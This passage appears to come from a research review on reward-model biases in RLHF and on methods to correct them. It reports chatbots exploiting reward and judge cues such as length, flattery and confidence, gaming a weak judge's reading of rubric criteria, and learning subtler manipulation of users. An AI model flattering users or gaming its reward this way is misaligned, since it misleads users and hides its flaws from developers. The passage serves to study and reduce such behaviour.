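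The usual tests would miss such a change. Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses, but a chatbot trained on it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Measuring several cues in the optimized chatbot's own responses solves the problem, but only for those cues. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none came with enough evidence of this kind.

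They also retested an earlier correction, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that estimate from the reward. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length in five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-*N* compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

### Correcting the reward model

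Other methods change the reward model itself. *One Bias After Another*, by some of the same researchers, compares a reward model's activations for two kinds of text, such as long and short correct answers. It then removes the direction of the average difference from the activations before the model calculates a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) looks for individual neurons that track a feature and holds each at its median value, altering fewer than 2% of neurons.

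*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares a set of corrections to the reward model's final layer, then applies the ones that matter most for each new dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrain reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the cue always loses. Both methods need someone to choose the biases beforehand.

| Method | Features tested | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
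| Removing a direction | Length, expressed doubt, answer position, agreement | Reduced the first three biases, though not in every model; no clean fix for agreement |
| Holding neurons at their medians | Length, paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks, bold text | Overall accuracy changed by −0.1 to +0.6 points on two benchmarks |
| Choosing corrections for each dataset | Length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy, emojis | Accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias |
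| Retraining on counterexamples | Length, lists, jargon, flattering agreement, vagueness | Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% |

None of the four methods was tried on social proof, scarcity, anchoring or curiosity gaps.

Agreement with users is hard to remove because users are often right. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on questions they could answer correctly on their own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. The probe penalty of Papadatos and Freedman may have worked better because it was tested on comments on poems, where there is no correct answer for the user to suggest.

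The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the best evidence that substitution is avoidable. They trained two small chatbots with an original reward model and with a corrected one, and had Claude Sonnet 5 score the responses. For one chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, the original reward raised the scores for sycophancy from 0.06 to 0.11 and for needless verbosity from 0.66 to 0.70. With the corrected reward, they fell to 0.03 and 0.55, and quality was about the same as with the original. So two biases can decline together when developers correct for several at once. But Claude did not score confidence, which Lamparth and colleagues suspect is the substitute cue.

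These studies also give reason to doubt that all optimized chatbots will converge on the same biases. Liu and colleagues found that the most useful corrections differed between reward models and between datasets. Several newer reward models, whose developers tried to remove the preference for length, penalize long answers so strongly that they sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that one reward model penalized confidence and formatting while another rewarded both, although it tested only two pairs of responses for each. If two companies started with the same human preferences but corrected different biases, one could end up with a blunt chatbot and the other with a verbose one.

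### Discounting biased feedback

Developers can also try to correct the feedback before a reward model learns from it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability *D* that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each choice then gets a weight

*w* = σ(*k*(θ − *D*))

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which discounting begins and *k* sets how sharply it does so. The reward model predicts choices with σ(*w* · (*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*))), so a choice with a weight near zero has little influence on the scores. The weight depends on which response the rater chose, and not only on the question. A rater who avoids a well-known trap therefore still counts fully.

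The researchers tested this on questions designed to reveal 29 biases, including anchoring. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A chatbot trained in the usual way on these ratings gave the unbiased answer only 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Optimization had amplified the raters' preference, as we would expect from the reweighting formula. With discounting, the chatbot gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time.

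The method depends on how well the judge recognizes a bias. Discounting improved results by over 80 points compared with ordinary training for the 21 biases that the judge recognized with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four on which it was close to guessing. The questions also had known answers, and the simulated raters made reasoning errors. Being swayed by a compliment is a different kind of mistake, which a judge may find harder to spot. In the simulated-user experiments of Williams and colleagues, filtering training conversations with a model judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

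Changing who gives the feedback may be simpler. A company could cheaply test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts by having the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger judge the same pairs of responses. Relying on strangers would help less with cues that also sway them, such as a confident tone.

### Written principles and model judges

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human ratings with written rules or supervision by models. A rule can require the judge to reward correcting a mistake, even when the correction is unwelcome, and a language model doesn't get tired or hurried.

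Model judges have biases too, though, and their bias toward sycophancy can be larger than people's. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people preferred the version with flattering agreement about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred it about 75 to 85% of the time. Using these models as judges instead of those people would have rewarded flattery, which the people's choices rewarded almost not at all. All three models now have successors, so current judges may be more or less biased.

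Written criteria don't remove the problem, because a rubric for kindness can reward agreement without mentioning it. A chatbot can also learn to satisfy the judge's reading of a rubric instead of the rubric itself. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which a weak model checked responses against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak model newly marked as met early in training, and 65% of those it newly marked as met later.

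If the judge favors jargon but users don't, the chatbot's answers become tiresome and users have reason to complain. But few users will complain about flattery if they favor it as much as the judge does, so the company may not find out about it.
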